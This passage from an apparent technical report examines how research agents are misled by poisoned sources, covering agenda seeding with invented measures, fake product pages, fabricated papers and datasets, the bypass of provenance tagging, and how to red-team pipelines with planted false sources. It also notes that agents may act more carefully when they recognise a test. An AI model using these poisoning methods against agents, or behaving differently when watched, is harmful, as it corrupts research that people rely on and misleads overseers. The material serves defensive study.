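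When a prompt urged caution, agents looked for independent evidence and opened a new page from an honest source in 17% of runs, up from about 2%. That share was the same for every version of the false pages, but agents recommended the fake brand more often with the most elaborate version (39% of runs) than with the simplest (29%). These figures cover only runs in which the agent saw the brand. On the elaborate version, Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind Anthropic's August AARs, recommended the fake brand less often, dropping from 52% to 33%, while GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed.

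Bi and colleagues' results suggest that agents often drop a false claim after finding independent evidence, but seldom look for that evidence. Their own conclusion is that checking rarely leads agents to correct themselves. With the cautious prompt, agents that had already accepted a false claim and then found independent evidence dropped the claim in 17 of 23 cases, though 23 cases are too few for a precise rate. Since agents seldom search for such evidence, an operator could have ordinary software require the search instead of relying on a prompt. The cautious prompt also added about 1.8 searches or page visits per question and 24.5% more tokens.

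Excluding all user-generated content keeps out every comment on sites like Reddit. Zhang and colleagues say this lowers the quality of reports, but the measured loss was small. Co-STORM's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. The researchers suspect that their scoring doesn't capture the loss of first-hand experience. An agent doing alignment research would lose more, because some of the field's research appears only on forums. A less strict rule would keep the posts and remove the comments beneath them, since comments are the easiest part for a stranger to add.

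Filtering out odd-looking text worked poorly. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors that measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The false comments were slightly more fluent than the genuine ones, so such a filter would have removed genuine comments instead. A similar filter reduced Pan and colleagues' score only from 38.5% to 29.3%.

Luo and colleagues designed provenance tagging specifically to counter agenda seeding. Before the agent searches for a named concept, software checks how many of the sites read so far have mentioned it. If only one has, the software labels the pages found through that search, and the agent must not let claims supported only by those pages decide the conclusion. The reasoning is sound, because pages found by searching for a term will mention it whether or not it matters.

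Tagging added almost no overhead and never made the agent miss the right answer in runs without an attack. But it took effect in only 21% of attacked runs, because the agent had often already seen the invented measure on more than one site. Tagging was nearly useless when the attacker put the measure on two sites from the start. A count of websites is too easy to fake, but the record of what led to each search is still valuable.

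### From shopping questions to scientific literature

Most of these tests used consumer or general questions, so their success rates may not apply to a scientific literature review. Luo and colleagues' collection was tiny compared with the web, and their agent read at least one of the attacker's pages in nearly every run. Pan and colleagues placed false documents among the candidates for every search, and they call their scores an upper bound for attacks through the web. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the altered page had to appear in the search results without help, but its short snippet always included the false words, which a real commenter could not guarantee.

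The results also depend on the models tested. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and Pan and colleagues used OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Luo and colleagues used newer models but switched off their extended reasoning. Bi and colleagues tested two models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning reduced the share of fake recommendations by 9 to 20 percentage points. A current agent with reasoning switched on would therefore probably resist agenda seeding better than these tests suggest.

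Scientific literature has some advantages. Strangers can't edit a preprint, so attacks through comments are limited to forums, wikis and discussion pages on code sites. A model's training data also covers the established benchmarks in a field, whereas it included nothing about the products Luo and colleagues invented. In Zhang and colleagues' test, questions about weight-loss supplements led to almost no recurring pages that users can edit, probably because health authorities dominate the results.

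Other features of research make it more vulnerable. Agenda seeding worked better with 6 genuine pages than with 18, and a new alignment question may have only a handful of papers. Pan and colleagues' scores were lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%) and much higher for factual surveys (33.5%) and forecasts (35.1%). A broad literature review is closer to a survey, so asking the agent to compare named methods may be safer than asking for an overview. New benchmarks also appear much more often in machine learning than new measures of robot vacuums do, so an agent has less reason to suspect one.

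### Planning so that one source cannot take over

The research plan, which sets out the questions and the measures of success, should be written before the agent reads anything an outsider could have influenced. GPT Researcher makes its plan after a first search, which is too late because the search results could have influenced it. A person can write the plan, or a model without internet access can draft it for a person to correct. For the sycophancy example, the plan would name the two methods, the benchmarks for choosing between them and the smallest difference that counts.

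Other sciences call this preregistration. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends it for AI research because it lets reviewers tell a prediction from an explanation formed after seeing the results. AI conferences and journals did not require it at the time. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) is about studies that use agents as participants, but one of its arguments also applies to agents doing research. Running one more variation takes an agent almost no effort, so little stops it from trying measures until one gives a striking result.

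Luo and colleagues point out that a research agent is useful because it changes its plan in response to what it reads, so fixing the plan in advance would remove that benefit. This is a good reason not to fix the questions, but a weaker reason not to fix the measures. The agent can follow new leads as long as it first answers the original question using the original measures. It can then add that B did better on a new benchmark proposed by one group. The user gets the same information, without the new benchmark changing the answer unnoticed.

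None of the four studies tested this design. It would be easy to try in Luo and colleagues' sandbox by naming the four ordinary criteria in the user's request. Anthropic's August harness already works partly this way because people chose the benchmarks before each run, so a false paper about a new measure couldn't change how the evaluator scored a method. Such a paper could still affect the next run if someone used the same literature to choose its benchmarks.

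The pipeline should also record which source caused each change of plan. For every new search, it should log the wording, the question the search serves, the term or claim that prompted it, and the document where that term or claim first appeared. Software should identify the document by searching the stored text, because the agent may be wrong about why it ran the search. If most of the new searches trace back to one paper, as they might have in the fusion example, a person should read that paper before the agent continues. The same rule applies to the shared survey in the August harness, where one entry could prompt searches by all five AARs.

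Any change to the measures needs its own log entry, because readers can't see the change in the finished report. In a test by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, an AI checker's accuracy on misused measures rose from 49% with the paper alone to 73.5% with the logs and code. A log that states each change and the reason for it should make checking easier still.

A new measure should need independent support before it can affect a conclusion. Two websites are not enough, as the bypass of provenance tagging showed. Luo and colleagues suggest checking links between publishers, the history of each page and when the idea first appeared. For a benchmark, the best support is a paper by a different group that ran it on its own models and has no stake in which method wins. Several papers that appear within a few weeks, cite each other and favour the same method should count as one source until someone shows they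 are independent.

If the benchmark is public, an agent that can run experiments can also test both methods on it and compare the scores with the published ones. This would expose invented results, but the benchmark could still measure something unimportant or be designed to favor one method. A person who knows the field should decide whether it measures what the user asked about. Until then, the agent can report the benchmark scores in a separate paragraph and leave them out of the ranking.

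## Weighing the evidence that remains

No screen catches every false paper, so an agent still has to decide how much to believe the papers that pass. It can use probability theory to work out how much weight to give a positive result that may have been fabricated, and how much a second paper or a new experiment would add to the evidence. These calculations can't identify which papers are false.

### What one positive paper is worth

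Suppose a preprint reports that a new training method reduces sycophancy. Let s be the chance that an honest study reports success if the method works, and let a be the chance that it reports success if the method doesn't work. Let f be the chance that someone fabricated the paper. A forger who wants people to adopt the method will report success whether or not it works.

If the method works, a positive paper can come from an honest study, with probability (1 − f) × s, or from a forger, with probability f. If the method doesn't work, the same reasoning gives (1 − f) × a + f. Dividing the first total by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the paper is if its claim is true than if it is false:

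likelihood ratio = ((1 − f) × s + f) / ((1 − f) × a + f)

The agent multiplies this ratio by the odds it gave the claim before reading the paper. If it gave the claim a 30% chance of being true, those odds were 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. With illustrative values of 0.8 for s and 0.1 for a, the ratio is 8 if fabrication never happens, and the agent's belief rises to 77%. If f is 5%, the ratio is 5.6 and belief rises to 71%. If f is 30%, the ratio is 2.3 and belief rises only to 50%.

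The ratio can never exceed 1/f, because the top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least f. With f at 5%, no single paper can multiply the odds by more than 20. One paper therefore can't raise a claim's probability from 1% to more than 17%, even if it reports a huge sample and a tiny margin of error, because a forger can make up a large sample size as easily as a small one.

Ioannidis (2005) used the same formula to study ordinary bias in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. There, u is the share of analyses that should have found nothing but that researchers report as findings anyway, and replacing u with f makes the two models identical. In a reply to critics with the same title, Ioannidis (2007) restated the ceiling as a condition that a finding can't become more likely true than false unless bias is smaller than the prior odds. With a prior of 30%, f would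 have to be below 43% even if honest experiments never erred.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in the critique that prompted this reply, objected that under the model, no study or combination of studies can provide more than modest evidence. They have a point about honest bias, since small liberties with the data produce a marginal result much more easily than an overwhelming one. But a forger can invent an overwhelming result as easily as a marginal one, so the limit on the evidence from a single paper seems right for fraud. Whether the limit also applies to a group of papers depends on whether one person could have forged them all.

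Honest research can also produce many misleading positive results. If ten teams try a useless method and each has a 10% chance of a false success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. An agent that knows only that at least one of the ten succeeded should raise its confidence that the method works from 30% to about 40%. That is a smaller increase than it should make for a single paper with a 30% chance of being fabricated.

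### Several papers, one origin

Now suppose the agent finds a second positive paper, and f is 5% for each. If the two are independent, their ratios multiply and belief rises from 71% to 93%. If one person forged both or neither, the agent has to treat them as a pair:

likelihood ratio for the pair = ((1 − f) × s² + f) / ((1 − f) × a² + f)

This comes to 11 instead of 31, and belief rises only to 83%.

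Additional positive papers from the same origin can even lower the agent's confidence that the method works. In this example, honest studies of a working method succeed 80% of the time, so all five would succeed only about a third of the time, whereas forged studies always report success. The agent's confidence is 76% after five unanimous papers that share an origin and 57% after ten. This assumes that honest researchers publish their failures. Where they don't, unanimity is less suspicious. A forger who understood this reasoning could also include a failure or two to make the papers look more credible.

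In medicine, false evidence has several times come in groups. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* (Mol, Bordewijk and colleagues, 2024) followed up the discovery that two separate trials of iron treatments in pregnancy, with only one author in common, contained duplicated tables. Another example comes from *Cochrane*, an article on research synthesis named after an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a medical question by a method fixed in advance. The article describes a review of starch solution for critically ill patients. The review's conclusions changed importantly after seven trials by one investigator were removed. Anyone who had treated those seven trials as independent evidence would have been badly misled.

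Honest papers can share an origin too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting several papers as independent evidence when they analyse the same dataset. For measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution, there is a standard formula for what k correlated sources are worth, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote:

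equivalent number of independent sources = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the papers' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten papers provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of papers provides more than two would. Nobody knows the exact correlation between two alignment papers, but an agent can look for likely causes, such as a shared benchmark, dataset, codebase or author. If ten papers test ten methods on one flawed benchmark, the flaw affects all ten results.

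### How language models count sources

An agent that reads many papers and writes a summary does not do this arithmetic explicitly. Experiments suggest that its implicit weighing of the evidence may also be poor.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that contradicted each other about an invented person, building or event. The models generally believed a government agency over a newspaper, and either of those over a private person or a social media user. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, every model favoured it over the government's, although the repetition added no information. Repeating the table shifted the models' preference by 30 percentage points on average, nearly as much as adding a second user who agreed with the first (34 points).

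When the researchers printed the table once and named both users above it, the shift was only 6 points. This suggests an easy precaution, which is for an agent's notes to state each claim only once and list the papers that make it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found something similar with false claims about invented people. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one news report, and 71% when given three identical reprints under different outlets' names. For phi4, another small model, the figure rose from 21% to 90%. A note saying that all three reports came from one wire story made no significant difference for either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims with the note, but without it accepted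 every claim that appeared in three different wordings.

The researchers then used software to find and remove the copies before the model saw them. In a test with 15,084 real news articles and inserted claims, phi4 had accepted between 57 and 67% of the false claims. Removing the copies cut this to 9% for plain copies, 14% for reworded copies, and 34% for reworded copies with invented details. The share of true claims that phi4 accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. The method does nothing against people who agree on a false claim and each write their own article, a problem that Metales and colleagues leave open. It also does nothing against someone who plants three separately written papers.

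Telling an agent to count each source once can make its estimates worse when errors from the same source are independent. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on newer models, using a puzzle with an exact answer. Two sources each issued three reports about a yes-or-no fact, each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly errors from the same source were correlated. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. With it, they followed it in all 744 cases and were typically off by about 21 percentage points, because they discarded two good reports out of every three. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when errors were independent, but better when the reports were pure copies.

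So a blanket rule can do harm. The best models can reason about dependence between papers when somebody tells them how much there is, but in a real literature nobody does. It makes sense for the agent to record what each paper shares with the others, and for ordinary software to combine the numbers under several assumptions about how much the papers overlap.

Asking a model to rate the trustworthiness of its sources before it rewrites an answer seems to add little. In a preliminary test of this in *ConflictScore* (2026), the score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that an unconfirmed claim about where a statement comes from changes how much weight models give it. It also finds that models adopt an outside error more readily when it matches a wrong answer they already found plausible, so a forger would do best with a modest, believable claim.

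Agents also make serious mistakes with sound evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared the conclusions of models and deep research agents with those of Cochrane reviews. Between 44.8 and 84.0% of each system's conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. A common error was reversing the effect of a treatment. An operator who worries only about f may overlook the larger source of error.

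### What the agent's own test adds

An agent that can run experiments can gather evidence that no outsider wrote. In the earlier example, the paper with a 30% chance of fabrication left the agent 50% confident that the method works. If the agent's own test detects a working method 80% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time, a success raises that confidence to 94% and a failure lowers it to 17%.

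The paper adds little to this confidence. An agent that started at 30% and saw its test succeed would reach 87% without having read the paper. The paper was mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows mathematically that repeating a study raises the probability that a positive finding is true. It cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied three or more times replicated consistently. Most of the other 160 could have failed to replicate consistently without any fraud.

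The 94% is correct only if the test is independent of the paper. If the agent downloads the forger's benchmark and runs the method on it, a useless method may pass far more than 5% of the time. The agent should use data from another source, and write its own code or at least read any code it borrows.

An agent that tries 150 useless methods should expect seven or eight to pass by luck, so it needs to retest the methods that pass on fresh data. One failure doesn't rule a method out, because the test misses one working method in five. A second, independent failure would lower the agent's estimate of the chance that the method works from 17% to about 4%.

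### The cost of filtering

Screening papers before weighing them lowers f among those that pass, but it also removes sound ones. If 1% of 1,000 papers are poisoned, a screen that catches 77% of poisoned papers and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones would flag about 8 poisoned papers and 20 sound ones. The screen's rates come from the data audit by Gyevnár and colleagues and serve only as an illustration.

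Among the sources that pass, the poisoned share falls from 1% to about 0.24%. But only 28% of the flagged sources are poisoned. With f = 0.28 in the formula, a flagged positive paper still raises belief from 30% to 51%. Deleting all 28 flagged sources would discard the real evidence in 20 honest ones.

If 10% of the sources were poisoned, the same screen would flag 77 poisoned and 18 sound ones, so most flags would be correct. It is reasonable to act faster on a flag when somebody has a motive to corrupt the evidence on the question.

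A low false-alarm rate alone is not a good reason to trust a check for retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models without web access about 161 well-known retracted articles. The models recognised fewer than one in five as retracted. They made only 55 false claims of retraction about 34,070 other articles, but few false claims are to be expected from models that rarely identify any article as retracted.

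### What medical reviewers have learned

Medicine has the most experience with this problem, because false trials have already changed its conclusions. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 3,902 meta-analyses (statistical poolings of several trials) that included at least one trial later retracted. Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of these meta-analyses and changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16.0%. Meta-analyses with fewer trials were more affected, and the odds of a reversal were 2.6 times higher with ten trials than with twenty or more. This is a concern for alignment research, where most questions have fewer than ten papers.

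Reviewers can't wait for retractions, so several groups have written checklists for trials that haven't been retracted. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 21 checks, developed with surveys of more than 130 experts. The checks cover retraction notices, registration and ethics approval, copied text or figures, and impossible or implausible results. The reviewer then grades the trial as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. By design, no formula turns failed checks into a grade. The reviewer excludes trials with serious concerns and does a sensitivity analysis for those with some concerns, comparing the review's results with and without them.

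Wilkinson and colleagues say the tool isn't a test for fraud, since an honest but fatal error can look the same. They also warn against measuring its accuracy by comparing its results with retractions, because journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. Medical reviewers therefore have no measured detection rate for the tool like the 77% above, and alignment researchers would have none for any checklist of their own.

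Such checklists have produced sobering results. Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, applied an older checklist to 206 studies from reviews of COVID-19 treatments. Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic (2023), in *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, applied another to 374 trials of nutrition in and after pregnancy.

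| | Weibel and colleagues | Weeks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies checked | 206 | 374 |
| Passed | 57 (28%) | 281 (75%) |
| Excluded outright | 59 | 3 |
| Set aside until someone resolves the doubts | 79 | 90 |
| Reviews or analyses whose reading changed | 9 of 20 | 6 of 18 |

(Another 11 of the COVID-19 studies turned out not to be randomised trials at all.)

The two checklists differ so much in strictness that their pass rates are a poor measure of how much fraud there was. Of the 59 COVID-19 trials that Weibel and colleagues excluded, 51 had no registration or a late one, and eight had been retracted. None were excluded for implausible results. A missing registration is a fault, but many honest researchers also fail to register their trials because they are careless with paperwork.

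The main loss was precision. The median number of trials in a COVID-19 meta-analysis fell from seven to two. Effects rarely changed direction, but the margins of error widened. A strict filter can therefore leave an agent with a vague answer instead of a usable one, which could benefit someone who profits from doubt.

Contacting researchers also resolved many flags. Weeks and colleagues tried to reach the researchers behind 125 doubtful trials but found no address for 18. Of the 43 who replied, 35 (about 80%) cleared up the doubts. Researchers with nothing to hide are presumably more likely to reply, so 80% is probably too high an estimate for all the flags. Still, an email can keep a good study from being wrongly rejected. In a fertility meta-analysis, *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, seven of the eight trials whose authors had shared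 individual participant data passed inspection, while all 14 full-text trials without such data failed. The reviewers used different checklists for the two groups, which may explain part of the gap.

Two trained people often disagree about what looks suspicious. In Weibel and colleagues' study, the first two assessors gave different verdicts on 31% of trials overall, and on 49% when judging whether the results were plausible. They agreed far more often on whether a journal had retracted the trial. An agent will probably also do better at looking up facts such as retractions than at judging whether a result is plausible.

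Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, propose using AI to run quick checks on every study and keeping the slow checks for those it flags. They want human reviewers to use the flags to set priorities, never as automatic verdicts, partly because scores based on an author's institution or record can be unfair. First-time users of INSPECT-SR took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that speed, checking 1,000 sources would take 750 hours, while checking only the 28 flagged ones would take 21 hours.

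### Rules that depend on what is at stake

How sure an agent needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. If acting on a true claim gains G and acting on a false one loses L, then acting is worthwhile when

probability that the claim is true > L / (L + G)

An agent loses little by trying out a training method for half an hour. If success would be worth 20 times what the attempt uses up, a 5% chance of success is enough to justify trying. If relying on a false claim in a safety assessment would do 19 times as much harm as the good done by relying on a true one, the agent needs to be 95% sure the claim is true. A single positive paper at f = 5% gives a 71% probability that the claim is true, which is well above the threshold for the experiment but far below the one for the assessment.

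An operator can turn this into three rules, according to what the agent wants to do with a source.

| What the source may do | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest an idea | A training method to try | It has gone through the screen for planted instructions |
| Support a conclusion | A literature review's claim that one method usually beats another | No serious concerns, and the conclusion survives the removal of any one origin |
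| Serve as the basis for costly or irreversible decisions | A benchmark that decides which methods win, or a claim in a safety assessment | The agent or an independent group has reproduced it |

The rules apply separately to each claim in a paper. An agent could freely try a preprint's method but refuse to rely on the preprint's claim that the method is safe.

The requirement in the middle row is what medical reviewers call a sensitivity analysis. The agent groups its papers by origin, leaves out one group at a time and checks whether the answer changes. Software can do this in seconds once someone has extracted the results, yet people skip it. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* describes a Cochrane review on preventing falls whose authors kept a retracted study after a peer reviewer had pointed out the retraction. They said the study wasn't central to their conclusions, but declined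 to run the analysis that would have tested this.

Some claims are too expensive to reproduce, for example because the experiment needs a frontier model that only its developer can train. An agent that relies on such a claim can state its conclusion conditionally ("if this result holds") and name the paper it depends on. The person making the decision can then judge whether to rely on that paper.

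### Published failures

A report that a method fails needs separate treatment, because an agent that believes it will rarely test the method again. Let g be the chance that someone fabricated the failure. The ratio is now

likelihood ratio = ((1 − g) × (1 − s) + g) / ((1 − g) × (1 − a) + g)

With the same s and a as before, an honest report of failure lowers belief from 30% to 9%. Belief falls to 10% if g is 5%, and to 17% if g is 30%. Even a report that the agent strongly distrusts can therefore move a method far down the agent's list.

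Faking a failure is probably no harder than faking a success, since Gyevnár and colleagues' attacks worked about equally well in both directions.

Ioannidis discussed how true findings can be missed or suppressed through measurement error, inefficient analysis or conflicts of interest. He thought this was probably less common than false positives but had no good large-scale evidence. His guess concerned ordinary research, where a positive result helps a career, so it gives little reassurance when a company wants a competitor's safety method to look useless.

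An honestly reported failure may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If the study was so small or badly tuned that it would have detected a working method only half the time, its failure should lower belief that the method works to 19%, not 9%.

An agent should reserve some of its attempts for methods that the literature has dismissed. Suppose it has 150 attempts and uses 15 of them on such methods, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 79%. The agent should choose these methods partly at random and partly by favoring those whose dismissal rests on a single source. One success in its own test would raise the probability that a method works from 10% to 64%, enough to justify a second test. When a retest would be expensive, the agent should at least list the method as "reported to fail by one group", so that a person can see what it left out and why.

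### When nobody knows f

All of this depends on f, which nobody can measure for a particular paper. Fraud rates for whole fields are uncertain, and they don't describe a question that someone has deliberately targeted. Turning a guess into "71%" may make it look scientific without making it more accurate.

The objection is right that 71% is too precise, and the agent shouldn't report it as a measurement. But many decisions need only a ranking of the options, and the ranking stays the same even when f changes a lot. The table uses the same prior, s and a as before.

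| Evidence | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 30% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive paper | 76% | 71% | 50% | 41% |
| Two positive papers, both forged or neither | 93% | 83% | 51% | 41% |
| Two independent positive papers | 96% | 93% | 70% | 53% |
| One positive paper and a successful test by the agent | 98% | 97% | 94% | 92% |

The agent's own test is the strongest evidence in every column, and two independent papers are stronger evidence than two that share an origin. A successful test leaves the agent more than 90% confident whether f is 1% or 50%, but with two papers that share an origin, its confidence drops from 93% to 41%. An operator who doesn't know f should therefore prefer evidence whose value depends little on it.

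It often helps to work out how large f would have to be to change the decision. If the agent needs to be 60% sure, one positive paper is enough as long as f is below about 15%. Judging whether f is above or below 15% is easier than estimating f itself. If the operator can't judge that, the decision should wait for a test or another independent source.

For a single paper, the agent can also average f over a range. If f is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, the agent can use 15.5%, which gives 60%. For several papers, averaging overstates the evidence, because if f is high for one of them, it is probably high for the others.

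The formula assumes that forgery is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and that assumption deserves more suspicion than the value of f. Ioannidis assumed the same about bias because researchers usually can't know which claims are true. But people have less reason to forge evidence for something that honest experiments would confirm anyway. Suppose forgers write 5% of all papers, positive and negative, on methods that work and 30% of those on methods that don't, and always report success. After reading a positive paper, the agent should then put the probability that the method works at 48%, slightly lower than if the rate were 30% for both. Forgery among false claims accounts for nearly all of the lost confidence, so a low average rate of fraud is little reassurance about a claim that honest researchers have had trouble confirming.

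## Testing the pipeline and correcting it when a source proves false

An operator can directly test whether a pipeline's screens, audits and rules for weighing evidence work together by feeding it sources known to be false and tracking what happens to them. Some false sources will still get through later, and others will look sound until a journal retracts them, so the operator also needs a way to undo what the pipeline has built on them.

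### Building a closed test

The test needs a closed set of saved papers, datasets and web pages with its own search engine, to which the evaluator adds the false sources. Luo and colleagues recommend a frozen snapshot of the web with a ranking method that can be swapped, because nobody can repeat a test on the live web exactly. None of the 34 studies they reviewed planted false evidence to test a commercial deep research product end to end. Doing so would have put real users at risk.

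The false sources should never go on a public server, even briefly. A peer-reviewed article cited the bixonimania preprints even though they included open statements that they were made up. Gyevnár and colleagues kept their false datasets in private repositories and uploaded them under pseudonyms, because an agent might have trusted a dataset more if it recognised the researchers. They also checked the logs for signs that an agent had noticed the repositories were not really public. Other evaluators should do the same, because an agent that recognises a test may behave more carefully than usual.

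One person should write the false sources and another the research questions, working separately from a short description of each topic. If the same person writes both, a question may share its wording with the false source, making that source too easy for the agent to find. The writer may also ask for the exact check that exposes the false source, which a normal user wouldn't think of.

The false sources used to test an alignment pipeline should include a claim that a useless training method works, a claim that a good method fails, a dataset with altered labels, a flawed benchmark and a paper with a planted instruction. They should also include an example of agenda seeding, in which an invented measure favours one option, because this attack got past most defences. In a system like Anthropic's August harness, the evaluator would give these sources to the librarians and count how many survey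 entries, mini-papers and experiments used them.

Testers should run each question with and without the false source, and with and without the defences. Luo and colleagues replayed the same model outputs in every condition until an attacker's page first appeared, so chance differences in the early searches could not affect the comparison. The undefended runs should also be recent. Gyevnár and colleagues repeated theirs before testing their defences, in case a model update had changed the agents' behaviour.

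### Measuring each stage separately

Suppose one agent finds a false source in 10% of runs and believes it in 90% of those, while another finds it in 90% of runs and believes it in 10% of those. Both reach the false conclusion in 9% of all runs. An attacker who improves the source's search ranking could make the first agent fail in most runs, but could raise the second agent's failure rate only slightly. The overall failure rate doesn't show this difference, and the first agent may look safe only because its searches usually missed the source.

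The evaluator should therefore record separately whether the agent found the source, read it, used it and included it in the conclusion. Gyevnár and colleagues did this, and also recorded whether the agent calculated statistics from the false data. The table compares the results of their shortest request with those of the one that asked for critical analysis.

| Share of 150 runs in which the agent | Shortest request | Critical request |
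|---|---|---|
| downloaded the false dataset | 90.7% | 76.7% |
| reported statistics based on it | 77.3% | 46.0% |
| drew the false conclusion | 61.3% | 26.7% |

Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the agents' apparent resistance to failed searches, which were either too narrow to find the false dataset or so broad that it got lost among the results. The table suggests that failed searches played a smaller role. Among runs that downloaded the dataset, 68% ended in the false conclusion with the shortest request and 35% with the critical one. If the critical request had only reduced downloads, about 52% of its runs would still have ended in the false conclusion. Missed downloads therefore explain about nine points of the 35-point overall drop in false conclusions between the two requests, and most of the drop came from agents that downloaded the dataset but set it aside.

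In a second test, the evaluator can give the false source directly to the agent. This measures how the agent treats the source, without using up runs on searches that fail to find it. The full test is still needed, because an agent may trust a document more or less if it didn't find the document itself.

### What zero successes prove

If an attack truly succeeds in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is

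(1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time would produce no success in 150 runs about 22% of the time. The provenance audit's result of zero full successes in 150 runs is therefore quite compatible with a true rate of 1%. The Wilson interval, which Gyevnár and colleagues use for their percentages, gives an upper limit after zero successes of

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.5% after 150 runs and 1.3% after 300. A slightly less cautious method, which bounds the rate only from above, gives about 3/n for n runs, or 2% and 1%. So about 300 runs without a success are needed to bound the rate near 1%. Only runs in which the agent read the source count towards a claim about how well it handles false sources. If it reads the source in 84% of runs, it takes about 357 attempts to get 300 that count.

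Running the same few sources more often has limited value, however. The 150 audited runs used only ten false datasets. If one in four of the datasets an attacker might make could beat the audit, a random set of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about those ten datasets than about a new one. An evaluator who can do 300 runs would learn more by testing 100 false sources three times each than by testing ten sources thirty times each.

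### Prepared attackers, lost work and the judge

A defence should also be tested against an adaptive attack, one written by someone who knows how the defence works. Luo and colleagues found that almost none of the 14 studies in their survey that evaluated a defence ran such a test. Their own provenance tagging did poorly against an adaptive attack. The attack writers should get the full instructions for the screens and audits, and a fixed number of practice attempts. The evaluator then scores their final sources on questions the writers haven't seen.

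An agent that rejects everything would pass all of these tests, so the evaluator also has to measure how often the defended pipeline still reaches the right answer when nobody is attacking it, how often it declines to answer, how many sound sources it discards, and how many tokens and how much time it uses. The sound sources should include some that look suspicious, such as a surprising result by an unknown author or a security paper that quotes attacks.

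False-alarm rates need a margin of error too. The provenance audit's 2% rate comes from three false alarms in 150 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 5.7%. With a rate in that range, the pipeline would discard between 7 and 57 of every 1,000 sound sources.

Reading hundreds of reports takes a long time, so evaluators often let a model score them. Gyevnár and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had one author also score a random tenth of the runs in each experiment. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80 in the first experiment and 0.76 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good overall, but it gives little assurance about rare outcomes. If the model had missed one full success among the audited runs, the author's sample would have had only a one-in-ten chance of including it. A better plan is for a person to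 read every run in which the agent used the false source, plus a random sample of the rest. For the audit, that would have been 60 runs and a few more.

### How slowly the literature corrects itself

Journals usually take years to retract a paper. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, a 2025 analysis of 15,461 retracted articles, found an average delay of about 2.5 years and a maximum of almost 12. The true average is probably higher, because the analysis covers articles published from 2012 to 2021 but stops counting retractions in 2024, so it misses slower retractions of the later articles. It also leaves out false papers that nobody has retracted.

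*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found that the median delay before retraction ranged from 41 days at the IEEE to 1,568 days, more than four years, at PLOS. The record of the computing society ACM is a particular concern for AI research. ACM made its first retraction in 2020, and 98.3% of its 354 retractions relate to a single incident. None was attributed to misconduct, plagiarism or doubtful data. The absence of a retraction notice is therefore almost no evidence that an ACM paper is sound.

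Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems can test hundreds or thousands of hypotheses before this kind of correction arrives. One run of the August harness tries about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, so about 20 runs could finish back to back within even the IEEE's median delay.

Retracted papers also keep gaining citations. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) randomly sampled 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and found that 53% were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had only one such citation, but one had 637. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) refers to a count of passages that cited retracted biomedical papers after their retraction, of which only 5.4% mentioned the retraction.

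An agent can also repeat a retracted claim from memory, without a search, if its model was trained on the retracted paper. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that about a third of the 38,422 retracted papers it looked for are in peS2o, a public collection of papers for training language models. Requiring every claim in a report to point to a stored source would catch such a claim, provided that software checks the link.

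### AI research tools and retracted papers

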